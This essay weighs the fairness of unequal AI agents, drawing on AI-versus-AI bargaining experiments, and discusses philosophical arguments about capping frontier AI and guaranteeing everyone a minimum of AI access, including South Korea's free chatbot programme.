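Export controls can leave a whole country with weaker AI than its rivals. A similar gap can open between two neighbours who each have an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal for its owner with little supervision. Their agents may negotiate the sale of a car between them, apply for the same job on their behalf, or argue opposite sides of a dispute over a fence. If one agent is much stronger, its owner's gain may be the other owner's loss. Limiting the stronger agent would then make the other owner better off, so it wouldn't be levelling down.

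That depends on how large an advantage a stronger agent gives and whether it also creates gains that both sides share.

### Trading real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy or sell, and each had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled in the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

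Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The price estimates cover only completed sales, and they may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at spotting good opportunities.

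People represented by the weaker model hardly noticed their losses. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, people rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These people saw their results from all four markets, though they didn't know which model had represented them. A shopper in a real market sees only one result and is even less likely to notice a loss. Competition can't be relied on to correct this, because people who don't know their agent is weak have no reason to replace it.

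The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and some had asked their agents to be nice. An agent working for a company under pressure to make money might press its advantage harder.

### Larger sums and stranger failures

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. They compared three weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators in their tests. When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, the price was 7% to 14% lower than when DeepSeek-R1 was on both sides. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, the price was 1% to 2% higher.

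The first figure measures the fall in the sale price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost profit. The seller's costs stay the same, so profit must have fallen by a larger percentage. For a seller with a 20% margin, a 7% price cut removes about a third of the profit. The comparison covers only 39 products, with an average price of about $1.4 million, so the most expensive items dominate the result.

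Some losses had little to do with the other side's strength. As a buyer, the smallest Qwen model in the main tests exceeded its owner's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1, and the problem was worse for owners with low budgets. Limiting a rival's agent would not make a weak agent better at keeping to a budget.

### Creating value and dividing it

When two agents negotiate only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied negotiations in which agents can also increase the total gain they share, called the surplus. A buyer who knows how well a product will sell and a seller who does not must agree on a quantity and a payment, and choosing the wrong quantity wastes part of the possible surplus. Over 9,840 negotiations with nine models, pairs of the weakest models captured 91.0% of the possible surplus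 and pairs of the strongest captured 98.9%.

Liang and Xu also paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. As a buyer, GPT-5-mini got 41.9% of the surplus from another GPT-5-mini but 35.2% from GPT-5.2. As a seller, it got 58.1% against another GPT-5-mini and 47.7% against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 got its larger share as a seller partly by holding out for longer.

Capability was only one influence on how the agents split the surplus, and the instructions on how patient each agent should be mattered far more. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to the other companies' strongest models. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason did not change its share.

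Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, ran over 5,000 games with more than 30 models and found that stronger agents increased the joint gain but also extracted more from weaker opponents. The shift from fair to exploitative play happened within the range of current frontier models. Bargaining over treaties held up better when the agents were unequal than the other two games in the study. A Princeton thesis of the same title (2026) had found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing up items and in diplomatic accords, so it isn't settled which kinds of negotiation protect the weaker side.

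An AI agent's results depend on its owner as well as its model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that then bargained for them. The results were, if anything, more unequal than when people bargained for themselves. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), people differed considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to do what its owner wants. Anthropic, by contrast, found that telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect. Either way, giving everyone the same model would not make their results equal.

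### How agents differ from earlier digital divides

Unequal access to technology is an old concern, but *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents create a new problem. The paper defines this problem as differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number.

AI agents differ from earlier tools in two ways. First, they let people delegate at scale. Someone with a faster internet connection still has to write each letter, while someone with a hundred agents is more like the manager of a large staff. Second, agents compete with each other directly. Unlike a better spreadsheet, a better negotiating agent can win money from the person whose agent it bargains with.

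Sharp and colleagues separate three kinds of advantage: having an agent at all, having a better one, and having more of them. Quality includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability and access to other software. They present evidence that several limited agents can outperform one advanced agent if they differ enough from each other, but that adding near-identical copies soon brings little benefit.

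*Agentic Inequality* does not treat a growing gap as inevitable. Cheap agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and fill in forms for people who could never afford an adviser. The paper is mostly a framework and a research agenda, and its claims about whole societies go well beyond what bargaining experiments have measured.

### Why a prioritarian might want a cap

If a stronger agent's advantage comes at the weaker side's expense, the agent is a positional good for its owner, because its value depends on what others have. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argued in 2006 that positional goods change the usual debate about equality. *Priority and Position* (Freiman 2014) sets out their argument, which uses education as its main example.

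Mary has a master's degree and Donna has a doctorate, and they apply for the same job. Other things equal, Donna gets it. If nobody could take a doctorate, Mary would know no more, but her degree would be worth more to an employer. So limiting the education of the best educated raises the absolute position of the less educated, at least in the job market. This gives prioritarians a reason to support the limit even if they place no value on equality.

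Freiman calls this levelling down, but notes that he isn't using the term in its usual sense, because the limit levels down education while making Mary's life better.

The argument also applies to agents. Suppose two people's agents compete for a prize worth 100 points of well-being, and each side's share equals its agent's strength divided by the total strength. With strengths of 4 and 1, the shares are 80 and 20. If a rule caps strength at 2, the shares become 67 and 33, so the weaker side gains the 13 points that the stronger side loses.

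Now let the stronger agent also enlarge the prize. With the cap, the two sides still get 67 and 33. Without it, they split a larger sum 80:20:

| Prize without the cap | Stronger side gets | Weaker side gets | Cap changes the stronger side by | Cap changes the weaker side by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | −13 | +13 |
| 130 | 104 | 26 | −37 | +7 |
| 167 | 133 | 33 | −67 | 0 |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | −93 | −7 |

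The cap stops helping the weaker side when the prize without it reaches about 167, because a fifth of 167 equals a third of 100. Beyond that point both sides lose from the cap and the gap between them shrinks, which is levelling down in the strict sense. In general, the cap helps the weaker side only if the prize grows by a factor of less than

(1 + s) / (1 + c)

where s is the stronger agent's strength without the cap, c is the cap, and the weaker agent's strength is 1. A tighter cap therefore takes more growth to defeat. At a cap of 1, which makes the agents equal, the limit is 250.

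As the prize without the cap grows, a prioritarian stops favouring the cap well before the weaker side does. If the prize is all the two people have, and each person's well-being counts by its square root, the cap is worth having only while the prize without it is below about 108. Above that, the stronger side's loss from the cap outweighs the weaker side's gain, even with extra weight on the gain. If the two people already have 100 and 40 points from elsewhere, the threshold is still about 107. So even prioritarians can favour a cap, as claimed, but on this formula only when the prize would grow little without it.

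The experiments give a rough idea of how much growth to expect. Going from 91.0% to 98.9% of the possible surplus makes the captured surplus about 9% larger. That would be just enough to turn this prioritarian against the cap, but far too little to make the weaker side prefer having no cap. To use the measured shares instead of the invented ones, suppose a rule made both sides use GPT-5-mini. The weaker buyer's share would rise from 35.2% to 41.9%, so GPT-5.2 would have to enlarge the surplus by 19% before that buyer did better without the rule. That was impossible in this game, because pairs of equal models already captured 96.1% of the possible surplus on average.

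### Freiman's reply

Freiman denies that education is really positional as a means to getting a job. He holds that a good isn't positional in principle if increasing its supply can make it more valuable to people who have less of it while leaving their rank unchanged.

He argues that education passes the test. Suppose Donna takes the research job, cures cancer, wins new funding and hires Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost. Donna is still better educated, yet Mary's master's degree is now worth more to her. The number of jobs is fixed at any given moment, but so is the number of apples, and apples aren't positional because we can grow more of them.

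By this standard, a strong agent isn't purely positional either, since stronger agents do enlarge the surplus. But Freiman accepts that a good can be positional in practice if growth helps the worse off too little or too slowly. The experiments suggest that skill at haggling is positional in this way. Once agents capture nearly all the surplus in a deal, greater skill mostly changes who gets it. Further growth would have to come from elsewhere, such as agents finding trades that nobody would otherwise have made. Anthropic's finding that Opus users completed more deals may be a sign of this, or those deals may have replaced ones that Haiku users would have made.

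Freiman's case is stronger over longer periods. Suppose the prize stays at 100 a year under the cap and grows by 5% a year without it. After about 11 years, the weaker side receives more each year without the cap, and after about 21 years its running total catches up. If growth is 1% a year, even the yearly amount takes more than fifty years to catch up, which is too long for most people alive now. Freiman makes a similar calculation for schooling. If cutting a year of education lowered growth from 3% to 2.42%, a worker who started on $20,000 would lose nearly $400,000 over a fifty-year career.

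His other objection is that people denied one way to stand out will find another. If no one could take a doctorate, employers would judge applicants by something else, perhaps something less useful than education. A cap on the strength of each agent would likewise push richer people towards running more agents, hiring human negotiators or paying experts to write their instructions. Some of this spending would be wasted, and some would restore their lead.

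There is waste without a cap too. If both sides double their agents' strength, from 4 and 1 to 8 and 2, the shares stay at 80 and 20 and both have paid for the upgrade. If the prize doesn't grow, a limit that kept both agents at their original strengths would leave both people better off. Freiman grants that arms races over qualifications are costly but expects people to start new ones if we ban the old ones. That is less worrying for agents, because people learn nothing from a race between negotiating agents, so whatever race replaced it is unlikely to be less useful.

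### Changing the contest

A cap is only one way to help the weaker side. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, points out that education helps people get jobs only because of how employers hire. If employers ignored qualifications beyond what a job requires, a doctorate would lose its edge over a master's degree without anybody giving up a doctorate. Cass calls this "depositionalization".

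Many market and institutional rules can reduce the advantage of having a stronger agent. If a shop must sell at a posted price, its agent can't charge more to a customer with a weaker agent. An employer can choose between applicants by watching them work, which makes a polished application less useful. A tribunal can limit the length of submissions, so that an agent able to produce a thousand pages of argument has less advantage over one that can produce ten.

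*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports that advocates of agents have also proposed credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. This could work between private sellers, but a customer who needs a particular insurer can't insist that it use a weaker agent. The same article argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users, but a cap on users' agents would make this harder.

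Changing how institutions work makes less difference in some contests. Cass distinguishes goods that give an advantage only because of how institutions happen to work from goods that consist in holding a certain rank, such as coming first in a race. However an employer fills a single vacancy, only one applicant gets it.

### Which uses are positional

AI is most clearly positional when the parties are dividing something that already exists. The clearest example is haggling over the price of a used car, and a dispute over a fixed sum of money is similar. A stronger agent may still create some value by settling the dispute early or helping the tribunal see who is right, but it can just as easily help the side that is wrong. Competing for a single job is positional for the applicants, although society gains if a good agent helps the right person apply. Competing for a flat or a scarce hospital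 appointment is also positional.

Medicine is mostly different, because a better diagnosis for one patient doesn't make another patient's diagnosis worse, and a new drug can treat both. Brighouse and Swift count health as partly competitive, because a healthier person can work longer and beat others to a job. That is true, but this advantage is a tiny part of the value of health to anyone. If a medical AI is safe, keeping it from the people who have it deprives them of a great deal without helping the people who lack it. Translation, learning for its own sake and fixing faults in one's own software are similar, since one person's use of AI for them does little or no harm to others.

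One general-purpose model can both diagnose patients and negotiate with consumers, so a cap on the model would take away the better diagnosis in order to stop the unfair negotiation. Any growth lost in medicine therefore counts against the cap. Sharp and colleagues' warning that caps on agents' power could constrain innovation is strongest here. A rule about which models may negotiate with consumers would sacrifice much less, though people could evade it by privately asking a stronger model for advice and typing the offers themselves. The rule would be easier to enforce against large companies, which keep records and have more to lose. These companies are also the most likely to have the stronger agent.

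In the example, raising the weaker agent's strength from 1 to 2 gives the same 67–33 split as capping the stronger one at 2, as long as the stronger side doesn't respond by buying more. Raising the weaker agent also leaves the prize at its full size, and the person who receives the better agent can use it to ask about an illness as well as to sell a car.

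## A guaranteed minimum of AI for everyone

Giving everyone the kind of help that a better agent gives the weaker side in a negotiation would guarantee each person some useful AI, no matter who controlled the most powerful systems. This minimum would also partly answer the objection to limiting the strongest AI, because people without access to it would still have useful AI.

An OpenAI policy paper from April 2026 combines possible controls on some AI systems with broad access to AI. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that presents the paper, calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In the passages Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI accepts that some systems may need controls for safety. It says that taking part in the economy should depend on useful, affordable AI, not on the most powerful models.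 According to The Decoder, the paper puts access to AI on a par with literacy or electricity. A commentary, *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, describes the proposal as "narrow top-end controls, universal access to ordinary AI".

OpenAI has not always supported such a minimum in practice. Tech Policy Press points out that the company lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a safety bill that included a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups.

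### Who uses AI now

ChatGPT use has grown quickly in low- and middle-income countries, far more than use of earlier, more technical AI tools did, which Sharp and colleagues link to its plain-language interface. But use can grow quickly from a low base while most people still have no AI. Someone who asks a free chatbot a few questions a week also gets much less from AI than a firm whose AI agents work all day. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continuing inequality in the most valuable uses.

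Gaps also exist inside rich countries. About 23 million South Koreans, or 44.5% of the population, use generative AI. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) cites press reports that people in affluent parts of the United States use AI more than people in disadvantaged regions. Frazier fears that justice will go to whoever has the largest AI budget, and compares this to eviction cases, where landlords hire lawyers and tenants do not.

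Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute (Goodman 2026, *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*).

### Four kinds of floor

South Korea has gone furthest in guaranteeing ordinary people a minimum of AI. Its programme, AI for All, offers every Korean a free chatbot without usage limits. In August, the government chose three groups of companies from six applicants to provide it (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). The launch date is 15 December (The Korea Herald, 2026, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*), and the programme runs until 2030 (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*).

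Universal basic compute is a much vaguer idea. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everybody might get "a slice of GPT-7's compute" instead of a basic income, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot reported that he never went into detail. OpenAI's policy paper proposes a public wealth fund instead, and Altman has separately suggested a way to finance one.

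Public computing programmes are older and give researchers and companies time on publicly owned computers. The European Union's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, has had a mandate since 2024 to set up "AI Factories" for training AI, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes.

| Floor | Who pays | Who receives | How much | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for All | The Korean government (512 Nvidia B200 chips in 2026, part of the running costs from 2027) and the operators | All 52 million Koreans | A free chatbot, and later a personal agent | Opens on 15 December |
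| Universal basic compute | Altman did not say | Everybody | A share of a frontier model's compute | An idea |
| Public wealth fund | Large companies, through a yearly levy of 2.5% of their market value, paid in shares | Every citizen | The returns on the shares | A proposal |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | European governments | European developers and researchers | Time on public supercomputers | Running |

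### How much AI the floors would provide

AI for All promises unlimited use, but it has a limited number of chips. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimates that 256 B200 chips could serve about 18.4 million people a day. This assumes that each chip produces about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model, each user asks four questions a day, each answer takes 500 tokens, and peak demand is six times the average.

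By the same method, all 512 chips could give each of the 52 million Koreans about 1,400 tokens a day, or nearly three short answers. That is plenty for a chatbot that only some people use, but far too little for the personal agents the government has promised from 2027. An agent that produced a million tokens on one long task would use the daily share of about 700 people. Some operators also plan to use larger models, which would serve fewer people per chip.

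The floor may also add less than it seems to. Most Koreans who use generative AI rely on foreign services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and Naver, the country's largest mobile platform, already offers free AI and declined to join. So price may not be why the other 29 million people don't use generative AI. AI agents linked to government services could help them more by finding benefits they haven't claimed. The science minister said the December launch would include such agents.

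Besides widening access, the programme favours Korean AI companies. Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, reports that at least half of the AI use must run on qualifying Korean models and at least another 30% on models from other Korean companies. Han quotes a policy analyst who calls this "essentially an industrial policy". A rule that only aimed to help the worst off would let operators use whichever model worked best for those people.

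A cap on AI research could free enough chips for a much larger floor. The example company in the reallocation plan cut capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute. If it had a million B200s and gave all the freed chips to a worldwide floor, there would be one chip for every 18,000 people, nearly six times South Korea's ratio. That would be enough for about 16 short answers per person per day. The company would presumably want payment, and it could earn more by selling the capacity to its own customers.

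### Using AI or owning it

If people could resell their compute, as Altman suggests, those who need money more than tokens would sell, probably to companies that already have a lot of compute. The guaranteed minimum would then work like a small basic income whose value rises and falls with the price of computing. A prioritarian should welcome the choice to sell, because it leaves poor people better off by their own judgement. A relational egalitarian has more reason to worry, because large companies would end up with the compute again and the sellers would still face stronger AI agents in negotiations and disputes.

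The wealth fund gives people ownership directly. If the levy took 2.5% of a company's value in shares each year and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22% of the company after ten years. That is slow compared with the pace of AI, but its stake would keep growing.

Whether a guaranteed minimum of AI or of capital does more for people's incomes depends on how much work AI takes over. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) examines universal basic capital, a scheme that gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. The paper models a future in which AI eventually performs every essential task. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, and the AI software people have no longer affects their incomes. A free chatbot would still be useful for learning or medical advice, but it would not earn its user a living.

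### Sharing benefits in return for accepting limits

The countries with the least AI could also bargain for a guaranteed minimum by accepting limits in exchange for a share of the benefits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar exchange.

The earlier example of export controls shows what such a bargain could achieve. The controls lowered the middle countries from 70 to 60 and the embargoed countries from 50 to 40, and left the leading group at 100. Suppose they also cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The leading group could then hand over 10 points if all went well, 4 to the middle group and 6 to the embargoed group:

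| Group | Expected well-being without controls | With controls only | With controls and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 80 | 90 | 81 |
| Middle | 56 | 54 | 57.6 |
| Embargoed | 40 | 36 | 41.4 |

With the controls alone, two of the three groups can expect to be worse off. Sharing leaves every group better off than it would have been without controls, but only if the controls reduce the risk enough for the total to grow. In this example, the risk has to fall below 12%.

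The promise is hard to make credible because the benefits would come after the limits, when the leading countries had already got what they wanted. Sending chips in advance would solve that but could defeat the purpose of the controls, since the recipients could use them to train the forbidden systems. Remote access to a data centre avoids this, but the host country can cut it off during any dispute. Sharing things that nobody can take back, such as medicines, vaccine designs and published research, seems the safest way to deliver the benefits.

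Existing help for poorer countries is aid, and they do not have to accept limits to receive it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks and donors help pay for computing time for institutions in low- and middle-income countries, and that public computing centres have an explicit duty to serve developing countries. The programmes it takes as models include national ones in the United States and Japan and newer international ones such as the International Computation and AI Network.

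### What counts as enough

Frankfurt's case for sufficiency, in a 1987 article reprinted in *On Inequality*, was about money. Temkin replies in *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003) that egalitarians readily agree that inequality of money does not matter in itself, because they care about how well people's lives go.

The philosopher Roger Crisp therefore extended the idea beyond money. He asks what an impartial, compassionate observer would want, and answers that compassion stops once a person's life is good enough. Non-trivial benefits to people below that point have absolute priority over benefits to anyone above it, and they matter more the worse off the people are. Above it, benefits still count, but it makes no difference who receives them.

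Someone who relies on sufficiency to defend a cap has to choose between the pure view and Crisp's. Suppose that "enough" is a well-being level of 40 and that a cap lowers half the population from 100 to 60. On the pure view this loss doesn't matter, but on Crisp's view the 40 points that each of these people loses count, even if no one has less than enough.

The pure view looks wrong here. People at 100 might lose their closest friendships, their hearing or twenty years of life and still be above 40. If a rule did that to millions of people and helped nobody, the pure view would count no loss, which leaves out most of what happened. It avoids the levelling-down objection only because it also places no value on narrowing the gap.

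Paula Casal (2007) separated two claims that supporters of sufficiency often make together. The positive claim is that it is important for people to live above some threshold, and the negative claim is that certain further principles of distribution are irrelevant. According to a summary by Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, she concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them. The case for a guaranteed minimum of AI requires only the positive claim. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, keeps part of the negative claim by arguing that once people have enough, our reasons to benefit them further change in nature but do not disappear.

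### The wine and the twenty-dollar bill

Crisp's main argument for ignoring differences above the threshold rests on a case set in Beverly Hills. We can give fine wine to 10 rich people, raising each person's well-being from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 super-rich people, raising each from 90 to 92. He thinks we should choose the 10,000 and that the rich have no special claim just because they are slightly worse off.

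Temkin suspects that the example misleads us because we may assume that two film stars live equally well even if one has twenty times the other's income. In that case, an egalitarian has no reason to favour either. Temkin would also rather that neither group got the wine while children die of preventable causes, even if the money could not go to the children. He thinks this would be fairer, and he is inclined to think it would be better overall.

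That is surprising from someone who would never blind the sighted for the sake of equality. The difference seems to be what people lose. A very rich person loses almost nothing by going without a bottle of wine, and nobody has to take anything away from them. Someone could likewise think it doesn't matter much if the richest users wait for a slightly better AI assistant, and still object strongly to delaying a cure.

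Temkin's second example leaves out the wealth and the starving children. His two daughters, Andrea and Becky, both have excellent lives, but Andrea's is a little better in every way. She finds a $20 bill each week on her walk, while Becky never does. Temkin says that if he saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. On Crisp's view, he has no reason to do this, because both daughters have enough. A prioritarian would also favour Becky because she is worse off, but Temkin favours her because he thinks it unfair that she is worse off through bad luck.

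The example is persuasive, but it shows only that fairness above the threshold matters. Because it involves just twenty dollars, it is little help in judging how much. Gaps in AI access will often be larger and will affect more than people's enjoyment. A tenant with a good free agent can have "enough AI" by any fixed standard and still lose their home if the landlord has a hundred better agents.

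### Enough treatment for an incurable disease

Suppose that "enough" health care means every treatment that now exists. A patient with an incurable disease who receives every existing treatment has enough, so by this standard delaying a cure does the patient no harm, which is absurd. The result is stranger still if scientists find a cure but can produce it for only 600 of 1,000 patients. The other 400 now lack an existing treatment and so fall short of enough, though nobody did before the discovery. Yet no patient is worse off, and 600 are cured.

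The threshold should therefore be defined by the life a person can live, regardless of which treatments currently exist. If dying young means not having enough, as the "full cup" view of lifespan holds, then a patient dying young of an incurable disease is already below the threshold. This gives a strong reason to develop a cure, and a sufficientarian may oppose delaying it.

The case for a cap depends on how dangerous the AI is. Suppose that 10% of people will fall below the threshold because of diseases that only the strongest AI could cure. A permanent cap leaves all of them below it. Without the cap, nobody falls below it if the AI is safe, and everybody does if the AI causes a catastrophe. Someone who wants as few people as possible below the threshold should therefore accept the cap only if the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. In the earlier example of a ban, the same person accepted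 a cap at any risk above zero, because only a catastrophe could put anyone below the threshold.

The risk needed to justify the cap is lower if the cures don't reach everyone. If they would reach only half of those patients, the sufficientarian should accept the cap at any risk above about 5%. So a guaranteed minimum that included new cures would weaken this case for a permanent cap, because the cap would then deprive more people of cures. A short delay is much easier to justify. If it would make only a tenth of the patients miss the cure, it is worthwhile at any risk above about 1%, provided it removes the risk.

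Giving absolute priority to everyone below the threshold creates the opposite problem. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that in a world with rare diseases and accidents that are hard to prevent, all discretionary spending would go to bringing harder and harder cases up to the threshold, leaving nothing for anyone to enjoy above it. With AI, we would have to use every spare chip on the rarest diseases, and nobody could use one to learn Italian or translate a letter. The sick should get strong but limited priority, which is close to what prioritarians believe.

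### A fixed floor or a share of the frontier

Frankfurt's own standard of enough is reasonable contentment, which can vary with people's aims and circumstances, as *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains. That would be an odd way to set a guaranteed minimum of AI. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026), who describes himself as comfortable and middle class, writes that running out of AI tokens is, with a little exaggeration, one of the biggest problems in his life. By Frankfurt's standard, he might not have enough AI, while a farmer who had never used it and didn't miss it would have enough.

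A government could instead guarantee a fixed level of ability, such as a model that can explain a medical letter and fill in a form. Or it could guarantee a proportion of whatever the best systems can do. Suppose the strength of the frontier is 100 now and grows by 50% a year, and that both floors start at 50. The last column uses the earlier formula for two agents competing for a prize:

| Years from now | Frontier | Fixed floor | Floor at half the frontier | Prize share on the fixed floor, against a frontier agent |
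|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 225 | 50 | 113 | 18% |
| 4 | 506 | 50 | 253 | 9% |

People on the moving floor keep 33% of the prize throughout. If a cap holds the frontier at 100, both floors stay at 50. Someone on the fixed floor then loses no strength and keeps their third of the prize. Someone on the moving floor is 203 points weaker after four years than they would be without the cap, and does no better in contests. A cap therefore complements a fixed floor, while a moving floor gives poor people a reason to want faster progress.

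The fixed floor also soon becomes very cheap. If the cost of running a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a floor that costs $100 a person now would cost little more than $1 in four years. A government could promise it for decades, although over that time it might become nearly worthless for getting a job.

Whether the guaranteed minimum should be a fixed level depends on the use. A fixed level may be enough for reading a medical letter, because the letter gets no harder when other people have better AI. In a job application or a legal dispute, what counts as enough depends on the AI that competitors or opponents have, so even a sufficientarian has to set the threshold by comparison. A fixed minimum may also be enough for recall rates in cancer screening, because a patient's scan is no less useful when someone else's is more accurate.

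Altman's "slice of GPT-7's compute" was a share of frontier AI, whereas the "useful, affordable" AI in OpenAI's 2026 paper is closer to a fixed level. For now, the number of chips sets South Korea's guaranteed minimum, and the government can add more chips.

A third option is to give everyone last year's frontier. At 50% growth a year, that is about two-thirds of the current frontier, and defenders would have a year to repair the flaws that a stronger model could exploit before everyone had access to it. If a cap stopped the frontier, this floor would catch up after a year, closing the gap by raising the worse off. A year may not be long enough for the most dangerous abilities, since software flaws are already being reported much faster than they are patched.

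### The post-growth case for limits

Some economists want limits on AI because they think rich societies already produce enough. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), Daniel O'Neill (not the philosopher Martin O'Neill), Vrizzi and colleagues apply "post-growth" economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. They would replace maximising with satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any one aim to the extreme. Their guide is economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram whose inner ring represents people's basic needs and whose outer ring represents the planet's environmental limits.

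Their policies combine a floor with ceilings. The floor could be universal public services or a guaranteed job, and the ceilings include maximum incomes, limits on data centres' energy use, and "compute budgets". They also want developers to favour AI tools over agents and suggest turning the leading AI laboratories into non-profits.

Most of this is not levelling down, because the limits are meant to benefit other people by reducing pollution, danger and the concentration of power. The proponents also argue that unlimited abundance could make people worse off, because the endless pursuit of pleasure can destroy the ability to feel it. If so, a cap would benefit even the people it restricts. But most things people want from stronger AI, such as cures or cheaper legal help, don't resemble an endless pursuit of pleasure.

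Their safety argument also has a weak step. They argue that developing AGI in an economy devoted to growth would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth, but companies train models to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise GDP. Competition for profit can still make companies careless, which is a good argument for regulation in any economy.

The strongest opposition comes from effective accelerationists, who want fast and unrestricted technological development. According to O'Neill and colleagues, they believe that everything good comes from growth and that human needs and wants are infinite. If that were true, no one would ever have enough, so a sufficiency threshold would make no sense. But even if a person's wants are endless, some are more urgent than others, as insulin is more urgent than a second holiday home.

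A more serious objection, long made against planned economies, is that no planner can work out how to allocate everything efficiently. O'Neill and colleagues reply that AGI might remove this obstacle, but that reply relies on the technology their limits would slow down.

O'Neill and colleagues also say that technology isn't what holds us back on climate change, since we already know we should stop burning fossil fuels. This is much less true of medicine, where many diseases have no treatment to share out. Health is one of the basic needs in the Doughnut, and they expect AI to improve it. On their own principles, then, a compute budget should leave generous room for medical research.
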